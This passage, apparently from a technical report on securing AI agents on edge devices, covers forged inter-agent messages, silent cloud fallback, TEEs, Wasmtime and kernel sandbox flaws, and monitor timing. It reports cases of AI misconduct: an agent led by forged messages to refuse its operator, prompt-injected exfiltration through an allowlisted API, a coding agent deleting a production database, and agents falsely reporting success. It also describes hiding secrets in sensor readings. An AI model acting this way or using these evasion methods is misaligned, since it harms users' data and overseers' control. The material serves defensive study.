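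- **Forged origin.** Each message names its sender, but nothing proves the name is true.
- **Diverging state.** Agents keep their own copies of shared information, and the copies drift apart. In the testbed this happened within minutes.
- **Induced distrust.** After a series of forged messages, the coordinating agent began to refuse real commands from its operator on the same channel. A person had to reassure it over Telegram, a messaging app.
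- **Silent use of the cloud.** An agent that runs short of local capacity can send its data to an outside model without telling anyone.
- **Late records.** A device can act before a record of the action reaches anyone, and a network failure lengthens the delay.

An agent that has been led to distrust the local network would be a particular problem in an offline greenhouse, because it couldn't use Telegram instead.

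### Whether a monitor could step in

A round trip from the Mac mini to the phone took about 23 milliseconds on average, and the path from the NUC took about 64. Zhan and colleagues conclude that a safety monitor could intercept a bad command in time, because a door lock needs roughly 500 milliseconds to move.

The testbed had no door lock, and the 500 milliseconds is an assumed figure. If it is right, a monitor that learned of the command after 64 milliseconds would have 436 milliseconds to judge it and send a cancellation, which the lock would have to accept while still moving. A fixed rule could judge the command in that time, but a language model that takes seconds to answer could not. Zhan and colleagues did not build a monitor, and they note that solid-state relays, which switch in under 5 milliseconds, are too fast for one.

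A monitor also has to receive the record. In a check of 100 commands from cooperative agents, every message carried complete details of its sender, time and purpose. Zhan and colleagues then sent the broker four kinds of hostile message, and it accepted them all: one with no sender, one with a false sender, a copy of an earlier command, and one published directly to a safety-critical channel. A rogue program could also write straight to an agent's inbox, bypassing the channel people used to supervise the system. The fast audit trail is therefore reliable only when agents cooperate.

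Zhan and colleagues recommend a signing key for each agent, protection against repeated messages, and limits on who may publish to each channel. The greenhouse's broker already has channel limits, and each valve command has a unique number that prevents accidental repeats. But a forger could choose a new number. To catch forgeries, the controller would have to check a signature covering the valve, the duration and the number.

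Network failures leave a longer gap. When Zhan and colleagues turned off the phone's Wi-Fi, the phone took 35.7 seconds to reach the broker again over a USB cable, and during that time it could neither receive commands nor publish records. Reconnecting to the broker took about 9 milliseconds once the network was back, so the broker did not cause the delay. Zhan and colleagues call 35.7 seconds a conservative upper bound because a phone would normally switch to a mobile network faster. That bound does not hold for a rural gateway with one connection, where an outage can last all night.

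The testbed later included a machine whose agent only kept records. The agent had no device credentials and sent no commands. It copied the supervised messages into a Git repository, which keeps every earlier version of its files. This record gives the agents a shared account of events and a way to recover after a restart, but it would miss any message that bypassed the supervised channel.

### The claim of zero egress

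Zhan and colleagues report that the local system sent no data outside the home in normal operation. They recorded ten minutes of traffic on the NUC while the system handled 50 messages, 200 sensor readings and 30 light commands, and found none going to outside addresses. For comparison, ten calls to a hosted model sent 64,981 bytes to three addresses.

The measurement covers device traffic on only one of the three machines. All three agents normally used hosted models, so to make a decision, an agent sent its instructions and the relevant readings to a model company. The recording shows that the home could switch its lights without the cloud, which home automation could already do before agents. The two workloads also differed, and Zhan and colleagues describe the comparison as directional only.

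In a more informative test, they forced the phone's agent to switch models by sending it 109 KB of sensor data, more than its original model could handle. The agent software rerouted the request to Anthropic's servers. The agent mentioned only a "brief glitch", the broker's messages looked normal, and no audit record showed the change. Only a recording of the network traffic showed the switch, as ten lookups of Anthropic's address. The paper calls the original model local, but its hardware list names Gemini 3.1 Pro, which runs in the cloud. If the list is right, the data went from one cloud company to another. Either way, the data reached a new company without the owner being told, and an attacker could cause the same switch by sending oversized input.

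The greenhouse's kernel rules would make this silent switch fail with an error, because they let the agent connect only to the model server and the proxy on its own board. They work without an internet connection and don't rely on the agent software to report its fallback.

Zhan and colleagues show that the connections between agents can fail even when every agent behaves well. They also argue that where an agent runs matters more for security than its model or prompts, but their study cannot support that ranking because it excluded attacks on the model.

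### Keeping the host out

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-protected area whose contents the device's ordinary operating system cannot read or alter. A Wasm sandbox keeps a script from harming the greenhouse board, while a TEE would protect the program inside it from the board's kernel or a person with administrator rights on the board.

Arm TrustZone, the usual trusted execution environment (TEE) on phones and small Arm boards, divides the processor between a normal world, which runs Linux or Android, and a secure world with its own small operating system. The secure world can access everything, but the normal world can't access the secure world's memory. Manufacturers use the secure world for small jobs such as storing keys.

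Language models are a poor fit for TrustZone, which protects only a few regions of memory, each of which must be one unbroken block. On a board with 16 GB, Wu and colleagues found that reserving an 8 GB block took 6.44 seconds, compared with 0.56 seconds for ordinary memory. Manufacturers also usually leave the neural processor outside the protected environment. An 8-billion-parameter model needed 30 seconds of computation before its first word without the neural processor, and 1.9 seconds with it.

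Wu and colleagues' system lets the ordinary kernel allocate the model's memory but not read it, and it produced the first word about ten times sooner than a plain TrustZone design. However, it adds a monitor to the trusted computing base, and a compromised kernel can still read an ordinary app's question before it enters the secure world and the answer after it leaves.

The Arm Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), a newer extension for phones, edge devices and servers, protects whole virtual machines, called realms. The hardware labels each page of memory with the world it belongs to and checks the label on every access. The ordinary hypervisor, the software that manages virtual machines, allocates processor time and memory to each realm but can't read its contents.

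CCA also provides attestation, a way for a remote party to check what is running before trusting it. At launch, trusted firmware calculates and signs a fingerprint of the realm's software. The remote party sends a password or a model only if the fingerprint matches the one it expects. According to *Sharing is caring* (2026), a realm can also add fingerprints of events that happen while it runs.

### AgenTEE

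*AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) uses CCA to divide an agent on an edge device into separate realms: one for the agent software, one for the model, and one for each outside application the agent uses. The companies that supply these parts may not trust each other. A model company wants to hide its weights (the numbers that make up the model), and an agent company wants to hide its instructions.

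Each realm starts from a public image that contains no secrets. It connects to the company that owns the component and sends a signed attestation. If the company recognises the software, it sends the component's private contents, such as the weights. The realms then attest to each other and exchange messages through shared memory that the ordinary operating system can't read. An app in the normal world passes the user's requests to the agent's realm.

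When Abdollahi and colleagues built AgenTEE, nobody sold hardware with CCA, so they used OpenCCA, a research prototype, on a Radxa Rock 5B board. They tested a chatbot and a travel planner, each with two small models, and timed nine queries per setting. AgenTEE took at most 5.14% longer than ordinary processes and at most 2.52% longer than ordinary virtual machines.

The board was slow, which the percentages don't show. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, a chatbot query took a median of 277.8 seconds in ordinary processes and 289.6 in AgenTEE. Passing messages between the realms took about 0.03 seconds, so nearly all the added time came from running the model inside a realm. These figures cover only the exchange between agent and model, not the overhead of attestation at startup or of a realm for an outside application. Since the board lacked real CCA hardware, the test also couldn't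 show how well the isolation resists attack.

AgenTEE's threat model excludes physical attacks and side channels, which both matter when a device is in someone else's hands. It also assumes that users trust their own device and the ordinary software that carries their requests, although the agent and model companies do not. A compromised operating system could therefore change "water bed 1" to "water bed 2" before the request reached the protected agent. It could also prevent the realm from running, since the hypervisor still schedules it.

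Startup also needs a connection. If the greenhouse lost power during an internet outage, the realms could not contact their owners to get the private parts, so the agent would not restart.

Moving an agent into a realm also hides its activity inside from the owner's kernel rules. The host's eBPF programs can still limit the virtual machine's network traffic, which passes through the host, but they can't monitor which files the agent opens, so the owner would need a second set of rules in the realm's own kernel. Qu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *RealmEye* that an attacker who takes over that inner kernel can hide behind the same isolation. They put a monitor in CCA's trusted firmware. The monitor can read a realm's memory, and it scans on its own schedule so that a hostile host can't warn the attacker of a scan. On a simulator, it detected both hidden processes and altered system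 calls. However, it would find an intrusion only after the fact, and it adds code to the firmware that every realm must trust.

### Wasm inside TrustZone

Vandenberghe and colleagues combined both directions of protection by running image-recognition models as Wasm modules inside TrustZone on an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Orin, a powerful edge computer already on sale. TrustZone protects the model from the operating system. With Wasm, developers don't have to rewrite the model for TrustZone's secure world, which lacks the standard C library and much else that ordinary programs use.

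The design works fully offline. Before shipping the device, the supplier burns a secret into fuses that only the secure world can read. The supplier then encrypts and signs each model. When the device needs a model, the normal world passes the encrypted file to a program in the secure world. That program checks the signature, derives the key from the secret, decrypts the module and runs it in WAMR. WaTZ, the earlier system this design builds on, needed a connection to a trusted party to obtain its keys.

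Wasm caused most of the slowdown. Recognising one image took 0.41 milliseconds with Wasm in TrustZone, 0.39 with Wasm in Linux, and 0.20 with native code in Linux. On a set of general calculations, Wasm took 22% longer than native code inside TrustZone.

Memory was the harder limit. The native version of the image model was 14.9 MiB, too large for the secure world's operating system to load, so there is no native time to compare. The Wasm version ran because WAMR takes its guest's memory from outside the space set aside for the program, but this leaves less memory for other secure programs and could stop them from working. A developer also can't tell how much memory will be available without knowing the exact device. Gemma 4 E2B, the small language model from the Raspberry Pi test, used about 100 times as much memory as this image model occupies. The system also lacks multithreading and access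 to the graphics processor.

The design suits models from a known supplier better than scripts from an agent, because only the supplier can sign modules. The greenhouse agent could not submit its morning script. Vandenberghe and colleagues also assume that everything in the secure world except the Wasm modules is free of flaws. A hostile module that escaped from WAMR in the secure world would gain more privileges than it would in the ordinary Linux account where the greenhouse runs its scripts. Like AgenTEE, the design treats physical attacks as out of scope, including TEE.fail, which intercepts data travelling between a processor and its memory.

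### Putting the checks in the TEE

*When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of TEEs for agents, says that a TEE will faithfully run an agent with flawed goals. The same is true of a hijacked agent. Suppose the greenhouse agent runs in a realm and reads a poisoned sensor log. The hardware keeps the kernel from altering the agent's code, and attestation correctly reports that the code is the approved version, because the sentence injected into the log arrived as data and left the code unchanged. The agent then requests water at the wrong hour, with stronger proof of the request's origin than it would have without the TEE.

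Restricting requests means checking them against a policy, and a trusted execution environment (TEE) can protect that check from tampering. Forough and colleagues describe Omega, a system for servers that checks each of an agent's tool calls against written rules inside a TEE before the call proceeds. The hardware stops the server's operator from changing the rules.

On the greenhouse board, the proxy is the part most worth protecting this way, because it holds the broker login and checks every watering request. Unlike the language model, it is small enough to run in TrustZone. Inside the secure world, it could protect its passwords and limits even if an attacker took over the Linux kernel. In the earlier design, that attack would have exposed both. The proxy would have to encrypt its connection to the broker, because its messages still pass through that kernel and port 1883 normally carries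 MQTT unencrypted. It would also need protection against rollback, since Forough and colleagues warn that an attacker may return a TEE to an older saved state. In the greenhouse, that could reset the record of how much water a bed has had that day.

An attacker who controls the kernel could still block the proxy's messages or send it any request that the agent is allowed to make. The proxy can't distinguish the agent's requests from ones the kernel has forged, so it would pass on a request for four minutes of water from either.

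## How often do the sandboxes themselves fail, and do fixes reach devices?

Every limit on the greenhouse agent depends on software that can itself have bugs. On 9 April 2026, the developers of Wasmtime, the runtime that confines the greenhouse scripts, published 12 security advisories at once, three times as many as in all of 2025. They rated two as critical, which doubled the number of critical advisories in the project's history.

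### The search behind the April advisories

Developers from Mozilla, the University of California San Diego, Akamai and F5 found 11 of the 12 flaws in a three-week search with tools built on language models. According to the Bytecode Alliance, a group of agents looked for possible bugs in Wasmtime's source code and then tried to reproduce each one. The search concentrated on Wasmtime's two compilers, Cranelift and Winch, and on the parts of the runtime where Rust leaves memory safety to the programmer. New results became rarer after the first week and stopped after the second. A user found the twelfth flaw, a minor one, in ordinary use.

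| Part of Wasmtime | Flaws found by the search | Most serious result |
|---|---|---|
| Winch compiler | 4 | A guest reads or writes the host's memory (critical) |
| Cranelift compiler | 2 | A guest reads or writes the host's memory (critical) |
| Passing text between components | 3 | The host writes outside the guest's memory, which by default crashes the host (moderate) |
| Passing other component values | 1 | The host crashes (moderate) |
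| Reusing memory for a new guest | 1 | A guest reads data left by an earlier one (low) |

More than half of these flaws were in the compilers. In such a case, the module is valid and the sandbox's rules are sound, but the compiler translates an instruction into machine code that does something slightly different. Validation can't catch this because it checks the module before translation.

The three text flaws had a simpler cause. Wasmtime's automated tests checked that valid text passed correctly between components, but did not try large numbers of invalid strings. The Bytecode Alliance thinks a test with many invalid strings could have found all three. An attacker is much more likely than an ordinary program to send invalid text.

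### Who the critical flaws affected

Neither critical flaw affected Cranelift on x86-64, the processor family in most PCs and servers. Production systems have historically used that combination most, so developers have examined it most closely.

The first critical flaw affected only hosts that had selected Winch instead of the default, Cranelift. The developers demonstrated it on 64-bit Arm. Winch has the same mistake on x86-64, but attackers may not be able to exploit it there. Guard regions and explicit bounds checks did not help, so Winch users had to upgrade or switch to Cranelift.

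The second affected Cranelift on 64-bit Arm. According to JuliaLang's *Wasmtime*, a copy of the advisory kept by the Julia programming language project, the module also had to use a 64-bit linear memory, and the host had to have turned off Wasmtime's protection against Spectre, a timing attack described below. That protection is on by default. With it off, the compiled code could check one address against the memory's bounds and then use another.

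A host can turn off Wasmtime's Spectre protection by accident. Wasmtime normally relies on the processor's hardware faults to catch some errors in a guest, and if a host disables that mechanism, Wasmtime disables the Spectre protection too. A developer who adapts Wasmtime to a very small system may have to disable the mechanism, because the system may have no way to report a hardware fault to the runtime. Anyone who disabled it on a 64-bit Arm board and left 64-bit memories enabled met every condition for a critical flaw.

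The greenhouse board avoids both flaws because it uses Cranelift with its default protections and its MicroPython interpreter has a 32-bit memory. An attacker normally exploits a compiler flaw by writing a module that contains the instructions the compiler gets wrong. A hijacked greenhouse script cannot add Wasm instructions, because it is only data for the interpreter's fixed module. Monperrus's prototype compiles and runs a new module for each program the model writes, so an attacker has much more influence over what the compiler receives.

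### Weaker testing on Arm

Fuzzing means running a program on many automatically generated inputs to find ones that make it fail. Wasmtime relies on OSS-Fuzz, a free Google service, for continuous fuzzing, but OSS-Fuzz has no 64-bit Arm machines. The developers fuzz the Arm compilers only occasionally, while changing them. Bytecode Alliance calls this a significant shortcoming, though it does not know whether continuous fuzzing would have found the Arm flaws. Most phones and small Linux boards have Arm processors, so edge devices mostly use the less-tested compilers.

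Cranelift also has a formal proof covering the rules that translate its internal instructions into machine instructions. One such rule might replace "multiply by 8" with "shift the binary digits three places left". A solver, a program that reasons about logical formulas, can prove that both versions give the same result for every one of a 32-bit number's roughly 4.3 billion values, without testing each one.

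The proof covers a mathematical model of the compiler's rules, and people have to update that model when the rules change. Wasmtime 32.0.0 changed some of the rules and introduced the critical Arm flaw, but nobody had updated the model. After the language-model search found the flaw, the developers updated the mathematical model, and the verification flagged the same flaw. With an up-to-date model, verification could therefore have caught it before release. The developers now plan to run the verification automatically on every change to these rules and to look for a way to fuzz continuously on Arm.

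### Wasmtime advisories since April

The stack.watch page *Wasmtime Bytecodealliance Wasmtime*, which collects public vulnerability records, had listed 62 Wasmtime vulnerabilities for 2026 by 13 November, compared with three for 2025. RustSec, the Rust community's security database, added nine more on 19 and 20 November, including one rated high severity.

Developers searched much harder for flaws, and some of those they found were old, so the increase does not mean that Wasmtime became 20 times less safe in a year. According to vuln.today's *Wasmtime*, one critical Arm flaw in the October records dates back to 2020. The records count flaws rather than attacks, and vuln.today knew of no public exploit for the Arm flaw when it published its analysis. Nobody has measured how often attackers escape from Wasmtime on real devices.

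The later flaws include more critical ones. The table gives the dates of the public records, which can appear some time after the fix.

| Record | What failed | Rating | Affected systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | A check on read-only files | High, 7.5 | Hosts that let a guest change a folder but only read its files |
| October | Handling of paths and links | High, 8.8 | macOS, and Linux kernels without a call named `openat2` |
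| October | A type check on components that wait for results | Critical, 9.4 | Wasmtime 39 and later, until the fix |
| October | Cranelift's internal numbering of values in very large functions | Critical, 9.9 | All processors, with the default compiler |
| October | Cranelift's translation of very large jump tables | Critical, 9.9 | 64-bit Arm, with the default compiler |

Two of the three critical flaws are not limited to Arm, so x86-64 users no longer have the advantage they had in April. The last three are again hard to exploit in the greenhouse, because its interpreter is fixed and an attacker would need to supply an unusual module or component.

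The file flaws matter more to the greenhouse because scripts can call file functions through the interpreter. The first let a guest erase the contents of a file it had permission only to read. If the greenhouse software made the log files read-only but still allowed changes to their folder, a hijacked script might have wiped the logs. OSV's *RUSTSEC-2026-0188* (2026) records a related flaw from June that let guests use links and renames to get around the same file permissions. The owner can avoid both problems by making both the folder and its files read-only.

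The second file flaw let a guest with write access to at least one permitted folder read and write every file that the host process could reach, including files outside the guest's folders. A read-only guest could follow an unsafe link only if one already existed. RustSec's *Filesystem sandbox escape when paths or symlinks contain trailing slashes* (2026) lists the fixed versions, from 24.0.13 to 47.0.4.

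Linux gained `openat2` in version 5.6, so a kernel without it is usually too old for eBPF on LSM hooks and for Landlock. Such a board had a weaker Wasm file sandbox and also lacked the best kernel controls for containing an escape. Running the agent under an ordinary user account could still protect the credentials file if another account owned it.

Most of the other records from October and November describe flaws that let a guest crash the host or exhaust its memory. They are rated lower than escapes, but a runtime crash would also stop the greenhouse agent. The owner could run each script in a separate process so that the agent survives and can report the failure. A control group covering both processes would also limit memory that Wasmtime doesn't count.

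Other flaws affected the limits themselves. An error in fuel counting let a specially built module run far longer than its budget allowed. A separate flaw, another time-of-check to time-of-use race, let a guest send network messages to addresses it was allowed only to receive from, because the address could change between the check and the send.

### Flaws in a runtime for small devices

WAMR, the runtime from the microcontroller tests, has had fewer published flaws than Wasmtime. stack.watch's *Bytecodealliance Bytecodealliance* lists three records from 5 November, all for flaws fixed in version 2.4.5:

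- WAMR's faster interpreter could write past the end of its own buffer while loading a module.
- An invalid starting value could let a guest read 4 to 12 bytes of leftover host memory for each variable.
- A WASI function checked that the guest had room for one result, then could write several, running past the end of the guest's memory.

The first could cause damage before any guest code ran, so a fuel limit would not help. A device can reduce this risk by accepting only signed modules, but that rules out scripted agents that generate their own modules.

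A memory error can do more harm on a microcontroller than on Linux, because the microcontroller's runtime often shares one memory with the drivers that operate pins and motors, and many devices have no separate processes to contain the damage. WAMR's flaws also matter for the TrustZone design in the previous section, which runs WAMR inside the secure world.

WAMR's short list does not show that it is safer than Wasmtime. Wasmtime's total rose after its developers began a large search, and a similar search might raise WAMR's too.

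### When the eBPF verifier is wrong

Once the eBPF verifier accepts a program, the kernel runs it without rechecking most of its memory accesses, so there is little to stop a bad access that the verifier missed.

Suppose an eBPF program reads or writes a 16-byte map entry at an offset it calculates. The verifier calculates that the offset is always between 0 and 15, so it accepts the program. If the verifier handles one arithmetic operation incorrectly, the real offset could be 200, and the kernel would read or write memory outside the entry.

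In CVE-2021-3490, a Linux flaw from 2021, the eBPF verifier calculated the wrong range after certain operations on 32-bit values. In CVE-2023-2163, which Google engineers found with an automated testing tool, the verifier sometimes treated two different states as equivalent and skipped checking an unsafe path. An attacker could use either flaw to read and write kernel memory.

The attacker first has to load an eBPF program. Linux once let ordinary users load some simple types of program, but version 5.16 turned this off by default, and several distributions did the same in their own kernels. The greenhouse's rules still work with this setting because a management program with administrator rights loads them.

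An older vendor kernel may still let ordinary users load eBPF programs. The owner can check this in `/proc/sys/kernel/unprivileged_bpf_disabled`, where 0 allows it and 1 or 2 restricts it to privileged processes. If the value is 1, even an administrator cannot change it until the board restarts. The agent never needs the system call that loads eBPF programs, so its seccomp filter can block that call too.

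### How one kernel flaw defeats several controls

In March 2022, the developer Max Kellermann disclosed Dirty Pipe, a flaw in Linux. The kernel keeps recently used parts of files in memory. A mistake in how it reused buffers let a process with permission to read a file change the copy in memory, and other programs would then read the changed version.

The greenhouse agent may read its program and schedule but not write to them. On a kernel with this flaw, a hijacked agent could have changed both, even if every control had enforced its rules correctly. Landlock and the eBPF rules would have let it open the files, because it opened them only for reading. Most seccomp filters would have allowed the system calls, which ordinary programs also use. A container would not have prevented the changes either.

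Flaws that let a process write to kernel memory are worse. The kernel stores a process's user account, seccomp filters, Landlock rules and links to eBPF programs as data in that memory. An attacker who can change this data can remove all of these restrictions, which is why adding a third layer that shared a flaw with the first two helped so little in the earlier calculation.

Kernel vulnerability counts are even harder to interpret than Wasmtime's. Since February 2024, the kernel's developers have assigned a public identifier to almost every fixed bug that might affect security. This produces thousands of records a year, many of them for bugs in drivers that a greenhouse board doesn't have. Few owners can work out which bugs affect them, so installing every stable kernel update is usually more practical than picking individual fixes.

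*Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that every successful breakout in tests of models inside container sandboxes exploited an already disclosed vulnerability. OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed incidents in 2026 in which their agents went past the intended network limits and reached outside systems.

### Spectre and what runtimes do about it

A side channel reveals information through an indirect effect, such as the time an operation takes. Spectre, which researchers disclosed in 2018, exploits guesses that processors make to save time. A processor often guesses the result of a check and continues before the check finishes. If the guess was wrong, it discards the work.

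Suppose a guest has 262,144 bytes of memory and tries to read byte 300,000. The processor may predict that the bounds check will pass and read a byte that belongs to the host. When the check fails, the processor discards the byte, so the guest never receives it. But the read can affect which data the processor keeps in its cache, a small, fast memory. A guest that measures how long its own later reads take may be able to infer the byte.

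Cranelift protects explicit bounds checks with an extra instruction that keeps the real address if the index is within bounds and substitutes a harmless one otherwise. The processor calculates this choice from the index instead of guessing it. Cranelift protects table lookups in a similar way. Default 32-bit memories on 64-bit machines mostly avoid the problem because they use guard regions instead of a check whose result the processor could guess wrongly.

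In April, this protection happened to prevent the critical Cranelift flaw, because with the protection on, Cranelift did not generate the instruction pattern that it mistranslated.

The extra instructions don't stop every variant of Spectre. A host can also withhold precise clocks from the guest and keep secrets in another process. The greenhouse already keeps its passwords in the proxy's process, and its scripts return only one number, which leaves them few ways to leak data. The risk also depends on the chip, since the Arm Cortex-A53 in many cheaper boards is not vulnerable to Spectre but the Cortex-A76 in the Raspberry Pi 5 is.

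Spectre is another reason to keep ordinary users from loading eBPF programs. These programs run inside the kernel, so when the processor speculatively runs the wrong instructions, it can access kernel data. The verifier adds protections for programs that ordinary users load, but in 2022 researchers at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam demonstrated a new Spectre variant that used unprivileged eBPF to get past existing defences.

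### From a released fix to the greenhouse

Wasmtime's developers announce serious fixes before they release them. *Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2026-05-21* (Crichton, 2026) gave users one day's notice of the fix for the read-only file flaw. The full advisory appears with the fix, so attackers learn about the flaw at the same time as device owners and can compare the old and new source code. A board that misses the update becomes easier to attack on the day the fix comes out.

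The greenhouse owner gets Wasmtime as part of the agent software, so the company that makes that software has to adopt the new version, rebuild its program and test it. If the company gets Wasmtime through another package, it first has to wait for an update to that package. JuliaLang's *Wasmtime with Winch compiler backend on aarch64 may allow a sandbox-escaping memory* (2026) lists 45.0.1 as the first version of Julia's package without April's Winch flaw. Wasmtime released the fix on 9 April, but version 45.0.0 didn't come out until 21 May, so users of Julia's package waited more than six weeks. OSV's *CVE-2026-34971* (2026) shows that Debian and Ubuntu also keep their own records of the Cranelift flaw, since each distribution has to determine which of its packages need the fix.

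Fixing a compiler flaw takes one more step, because updating the compiler does not repair machine code that an older version has already produced. The greenhouse loads a precompiled MicroPython interpreter, so someone has to recompile it with the fixed compiler and deliver it with the new runtime.

A kernel fix often takes longer. It goes from the Linux developers to the chip supplier's version of the kernel, then to the device maker, which builds and tests a complete firmware image. Any of them may have stopped supporting the product. Even a company that wants to act quickly has to make sure the update won't leave a remote device unable to start. A common solution is to store two copies of the system, so the device can write the update over the unused copy, start from it, and return to the old one if the new one fails.

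Suppose the agent company takes 14 days to adopt a fix, and the device maker takes 30 days to build and test the firmware. If the board goes online once every 30 days, it waits an average of another 15. The total is

14 + 30 + 15 = 59 days.

These delays are illustrative. Connecting the board every day would save about two weeks, but the other six would remain.

New fixes can arrive faster than this. Wasmtime's version 36 line went from 36.0.7 in April to the fixed version, 36.0.20, by 13 November. That is 13 releases in 218 days, or about one every 17 days. With a 59-day delay, the greenhouse would usually be three or four releases behind. Not every release would matter to it, but somebody would have to read the advisories to find out which ones do.

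Staying on an older version of Wasmtime can delay security fixes, even when that version is still supported. Wasmtime supports every twelfth version for two years and other versions for about two months, so a gateway maker would normally choose version 36 or 48. Version 43.0.0 had the fix for the flaw in Cranelift's numbering by early April, but version 36 did not get it until 36.0.19, months later. The developers may not have recognised the original change as a security fix.

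Until an update arrives, the owner can reduce the number of flaws that apply by leaving out features the greenhouse does not need: Winch, 64-bit memories and components that wait for results. The owner can also carry a signed update to the board on a memory stick, as with the signed rules. Carrying updates by hand works for one greenhouse, but not for a company with thousands of boards in different fields.

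### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires so far

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security duties for makers of hardware and software sold in the EU, if the product can connect to a network or another device. It entered into force in December 2024, but most of its duties do not apply yet.

| Duty of the manufacturer | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Report flaws that attackers are exploiting, and severe security incidents | 11 September 2026 |
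| Sell products without known exploitable flaws and with secure default settings | 11 December 2027 |
| Fix flaws throughout a support period, normally at least five years | 11 December 2027 |
| Keep each security update available for at least ten years, or until support ends if that is later | 11 December 2027 |

The reporting duty already covers products sold before 2026. A manufacturer that learns of an exploited flaw must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, more details within 72 hours, and a final report no later than 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. It must also inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves.

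If attackers started exploiting the greenhouse board's kernel today, the Act would require the board's maker to report the flaw but not to release a fix. The support duties will apply only to products placed on the EU market from 11 December 2027 and to older products that are substantially modified after that date. A board bought in 2026 could therefore stay in use for a decade without the Act ever requiring updates for it.

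Five years is also short for this kind of equipment. If the owner installs a board in 2028 and uses it until 2038, the maker may stop releasing fixes halfway through. Under the Act, manufacturers can set a shorter period for products with a shorter expected life, but should set a longer one for products that people normally use for longer, so a maker of industrial gateways may have to offer more than five years.

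Responsibility is harder to assign if the owner assembles the system. The board's maker must support the board, and a company that sells agent software must support that software. But a grower who combines the two with free software for personal use has not put a product on the market, so nobody has a legal duty to test the combination or recompile its interpreter. Under the Act, manufacturers must also install security updates automatically by default where suitable, but someone still has to bring updates to a board without a connection.

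## What harm can an agent do inside a sandbox that works?

Even if every layer on the greenhouse board is up to date and enforces its rules correctly, the agent can still misuse anything those rules permit. This is because a sandbox checks which file, address or function a request involves, but not whether the request is sensible. In May 2026, Anthropic described several cases from its own products in which harm was still possible even though the boundary held.

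### An approved address can carry data out

Anthropic's Cowork can contact only addresses on an approved list. The list has to include Anthropic's own API, which programs use to access its models and other services. An outsider reported that this entry alone was enough to leak files. A file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because its destination was on the list.

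Anthropic now treats each entry on an allowlist as a grant of capability, because allowing an address allows every function behind it. A rule on web paths, like those Sandlock offers, could have blocked all uploads but could not have distinguished the user's account from the attacker's. Information-flow labels could have stopped the upload, but a strict label would also have kept Claude from reaching its model.

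Anthropic fixed this by adding a second proxy, inside the virtual machine, that passes a request to the API only if it carries the session token issued to that machine, so requests with an attacker's key are rejected. The check has to happen inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. However, code that took over the virtual machine's kernel could probably disable this proxy.

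The greenhouse proxy adds the upload login itself, so the agent cannot substitute another account, but the agent still chooses which numbers to send. Ten readings, each a whole number from 0 to 100, can carry about 66 bits, enough for eight characters of text. A hijacked agent could encode a short secret in false readings, and anyone able to read the summaries could decode it, so the owner still has to keep secrets where the agent cannot read them.

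### When the user passes on the attack

In the internal exercise described at the start, a deceived employee's prompt led Claude to send out credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic responded by limiting file access and egress. Its model-level defences rely on the user's intent, and because the user had typed the request, a classifier had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic expects that a human contractor would have followed the same instructions.

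Staff later shared the prompt on the company's chat system, where other internal agents could read it, and added a marker string to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked it up.

Asking the employee for approval might not have helped, since users approved about 93% of permission requests. In response to that figure, Anthropic built a sandbox in which its coding agent can work without asking, and permission requests fell by 84%. It then added auto mode, the model-based review that Sistla and colleagues compared with Tether. By Anthropic's figures, auto mode wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of actions that exceed what the user wanted. Because of those misses, Anthropic recommends using auto mode inside a sandbox.

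### What isolation hides

Many companies install endpoint detection and response software, which monitors each computer for signs of an attack. On a computer running Cowork, this software shows the virtual machine as a single process and cannot inspect the files or programs inside it. When customers' security teams complained, Anthropic offered event logs that administrators can retrieve afterwards. The company acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

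If a hijacked agent leaks data through an approved service, even a complete log may show only a successful, authorised request.

The greenhouse's Wasm sandbox has a similar drawback. An eBPF program can record that the agent process opened a sensor log, but not which script inside the interpreter requested it. The agent software should therefore record each script, the folders it could access and the result it returned.

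### Errors in files the agent may change

An agent can cause the same damage with no attacker involved. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car-rental firms. The deletion took nine seconds, according to the founder's account in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that the agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its login details. It tried to fix this with an access token meant for a limited task, but the token had much broader permissions. A single call deleted the storage volume that held the database and its backups. The cloud provider required no confirmation, and the most recent restore point was months old. A narrower token would have prevented the deletion, and separate backups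 would have made the data easier to restore.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Of the 207 reports with confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack, agents overwrote data in 44%, deleted it in 39% and leaked it in 17%. In 40% of the cases with a known outcome, nobody could fully recover the data or secrets. In 68% of the reports that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, so an agent's own report of success is weak evidence. The study cannot show how common these failures are, because people rarely post about uneventful runs.

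Zhong and colleagues found that sandboxes often blocked legitimate builds and tests, which led some users to turn the sandboxes off. The sandboxes also often failed to protect the files inside them. Cowork offers a folder setting that allows reading and writing but not deletion. This helps, but an agent can still destroy a file's contents by overwriting them, which was a more common problem in the study than deletion.

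### Holding file changes until someone checks them

A copy-on-write workspace keeps the original files unchanged while the agent works. When the agent edits a file, the system copies it to a separate layer and changes the copy. When the agent deletes a file, the system adds a marker that hides the original. The agent sees its changes in later reads. At the end, a person or program can commit the changes, which applies them to the originals, or abort them, which discards the layer.

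Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a Linux filesystem that works this way. It also takes a snapshot after each command, lists the changed files for the agent, and lets the agent return to an earlier snapshot. Only the user can commit the changes. Returning to a snapshot doesn't help if the agent has already read a password, so YoloFS can also prompt the user before the agent opens a sensitive file.

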